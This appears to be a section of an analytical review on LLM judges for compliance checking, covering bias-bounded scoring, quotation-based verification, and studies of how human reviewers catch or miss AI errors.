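Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical guarantee, though a narrower one than the title suggests. The tester takes a fixed batch of cases, D, and picks a kind of change that shouldn't affect the scores, such as reformatting. The judge scores the batch before and after many random changes of that kind, which gives Δ, the typical (root-mean-square) change in the scores. The method then pulls all scores toward a common centre and adds a little random noise. If M(D) is the resulting set of scores and D′ is a changed batch, the guarantee is

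Pr(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a random change of the chosen kind will move the scores by more than 0.5 in total (the square root of the sum of squared changes) at most 1 per cent of the time. The proof requires τ to exceed Δ√(2/δ), so Δ must be below about 0.035 for these values. If the judge's scores vary too much to meet that limit, they must be shrunk toward the centre until they do. The theorem allows the noise to be arbitrarily small, so the guarantee comes mostly from the shrinking.

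Feuer and colleagues tested four older judges on answers to 500 chatbot questions. The adjusted scores correlated with the original ones at 0.61 to 0.99, depending on the judge and the kind of bias.

The guarantee is about stability, and Feuer and colleagues make no claim about accuracy. A judge that gave every policy the top score would satisfy the guarantee. The guarantee also holds only for that batch and that kind of change. It covers an unknown bias only if the bias's effect is no larger than the measured one. Measuring Δ on too few changes could make it look smaller than it is.

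For compliance, the method could limit how much a sentence such as "This policy complies with ISO 27002" affects a score. The tester would have to choose the changes carefully. Feuer and colleagues include subtle planted errors in their examples of possible changes, but a policy's score should fall when its named owner is removed, and limiting that drop would make overstatement worse.

### Checking each element against a quotation

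PACE, in which the model gives its verdict before listing the gaps, showed that procedure can matter as much as the choice of model. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) divides the assessment into more steps, turning provisions into executable code and then expanding a checklist of questions to fit the facts of each case. With a checklist, a policy can't pass just because it is on the right subject. But each added check is another chance to report a false gap, as in the earlier calculation where a complete policy failed a four-part check 28 per cent of the time. Whoever writes the checklist also has to find every element of the requirement, and *GraphCompliance* (2025) points out that a provision may depend on a definition, an exception or a cross-reference that a search for similar text won't return.

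Requiring a quotation for each element makes the answers easier to check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for court staff that works this way. GPT-4.1 first copies the passages and tables that bear on a requirement. A program then searches the original file for each one and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a verdict using the remaining passages. This process would stop models from attributing the requirement's wording to a policy, as some did in Negi and colleagues' test. It can't show that a genuine quotation is sufficient, and no quotation can prove that something is absent.

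### Do reviewers catch a false "adequate"?

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant on 66 law students, who reviewed real requests by debt buyers for default judgments (rulings against people who haven't responded to a lawsuit). Each case had to meet seven requirements, such as evidence of who had owned the debt. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and 26 per cent faster.

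| What the defect should lead to | Cases with the defect | Defects missed: alone → with assistant | False alarms: alone → with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 27% → 18% | 18% → 9% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 39% → 6% | 7% → 9% |
| An amended filing | 44 | 14% → 11% | 31% → 18% |

For two of the three kinds of defect, both error rates fell, which moving a threshold can't achieve. But the numbers are small, and the improvement in missed defects in the top row is a single case. The website also marked any requirement left unanswered after ten minutes as satisfied, so the unaided students, who were slower, may have missed some defects because they ran out of time.

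The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but for most requirements they accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that an unaided student had got right. The assistant alone was within three points of the assisted students on every requirement, so their review added little accuracy on average. Both did much better than the court appears to have done. Of the 92 requests that Worledge and colleagues examined, six had a defect that should have blocked the judgment. The court, whose attorneys have about four minutes per case, rejected none of the six on these grounds.

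The way a tool presents its answer affects how often people catch its errors. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked members of the public in Germany to match illegal social media posts to the right provision of criminal law. Some saw one provision suggested by an AI, with a reason, and others saw AI arguments for and against several. When the AI was wrong, 46 per cent of the first group and 74 per cent of the second chose correctly. When it was right, the figures were 87 and 82 per cent, a difference that could be chance, and the second group's median time was about half a minute longer. People were most easily misled when the wrong provision was closely related to the right one. The nearest equivalent in compliance is probably rating a requirement "fully covered" when it is only "partly covered", so a tool might do better to show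 the best evidence for and against full coverage than to give a verdict.

Reviewers may find a harsh mistake harder to overrule than a lenient one. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers reviewed a mark of 5 out of 10 on a piece of student work that deserved either 8 or 2. When the mark was too generous, they corrected it about equally well whether it was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. When it was too harsh, their own marks ended up 22 per cent further from the fair one if it was labelled as an AI's rather than a colleague's. A company that tunes its model to be strict therefore can't count on reviewers to remove the false gaps. Reviewers may also be worse at catching false "adequate" verdicts than the teachers were at correcting generous marks, because the teachers had a list showing which answers were right and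 wrong, while policy reviewers get no list of what is missing.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when the correction took extra work. In a typical compliance tool, accepting "fully covered" takes a click, while reporting a gap means describing it. Requiring the reviewer to attach a quotation for every element before closing a file would make the two choices take similar effort.

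Another option is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), this reduces over-reliance but uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save. A warning takes less time. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93 per cent of participants who had been told that the AI makes mistakes reported noticing some, compared with 82 per cent of the others. However, people who notice errors may not correct them.

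High agreement between reviewers and a tool doesn't show whether the review works. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), people testing an AI system kept an automatic detector's category for 96 per cent of 275 flagged responses. The detector may have been very good, or the people may have deferred to it. Planting a few known false "adequate" verdicts among a reviewer's files would distinguish between these explanations.

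Companies can't have a person review every verdict, so they have to choose which ones to send. The model's confidence is a poor guide. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), three assistants answered 60 questions on Indian contract law, and the rate of wrong answers given with high confidence ranged from 6.7 per cent for ChatGPT to 31.7 per cent for Meta AI. The verdict is a better guide, because every overstatement that closes a file is a "fully covered" answer. At Organisation A, if an expert reread only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "fully covered" verdicts, about 147 in all, and caught four in five of the errors, the share of wrongly closed files would fall from 29 per cent to about 7.
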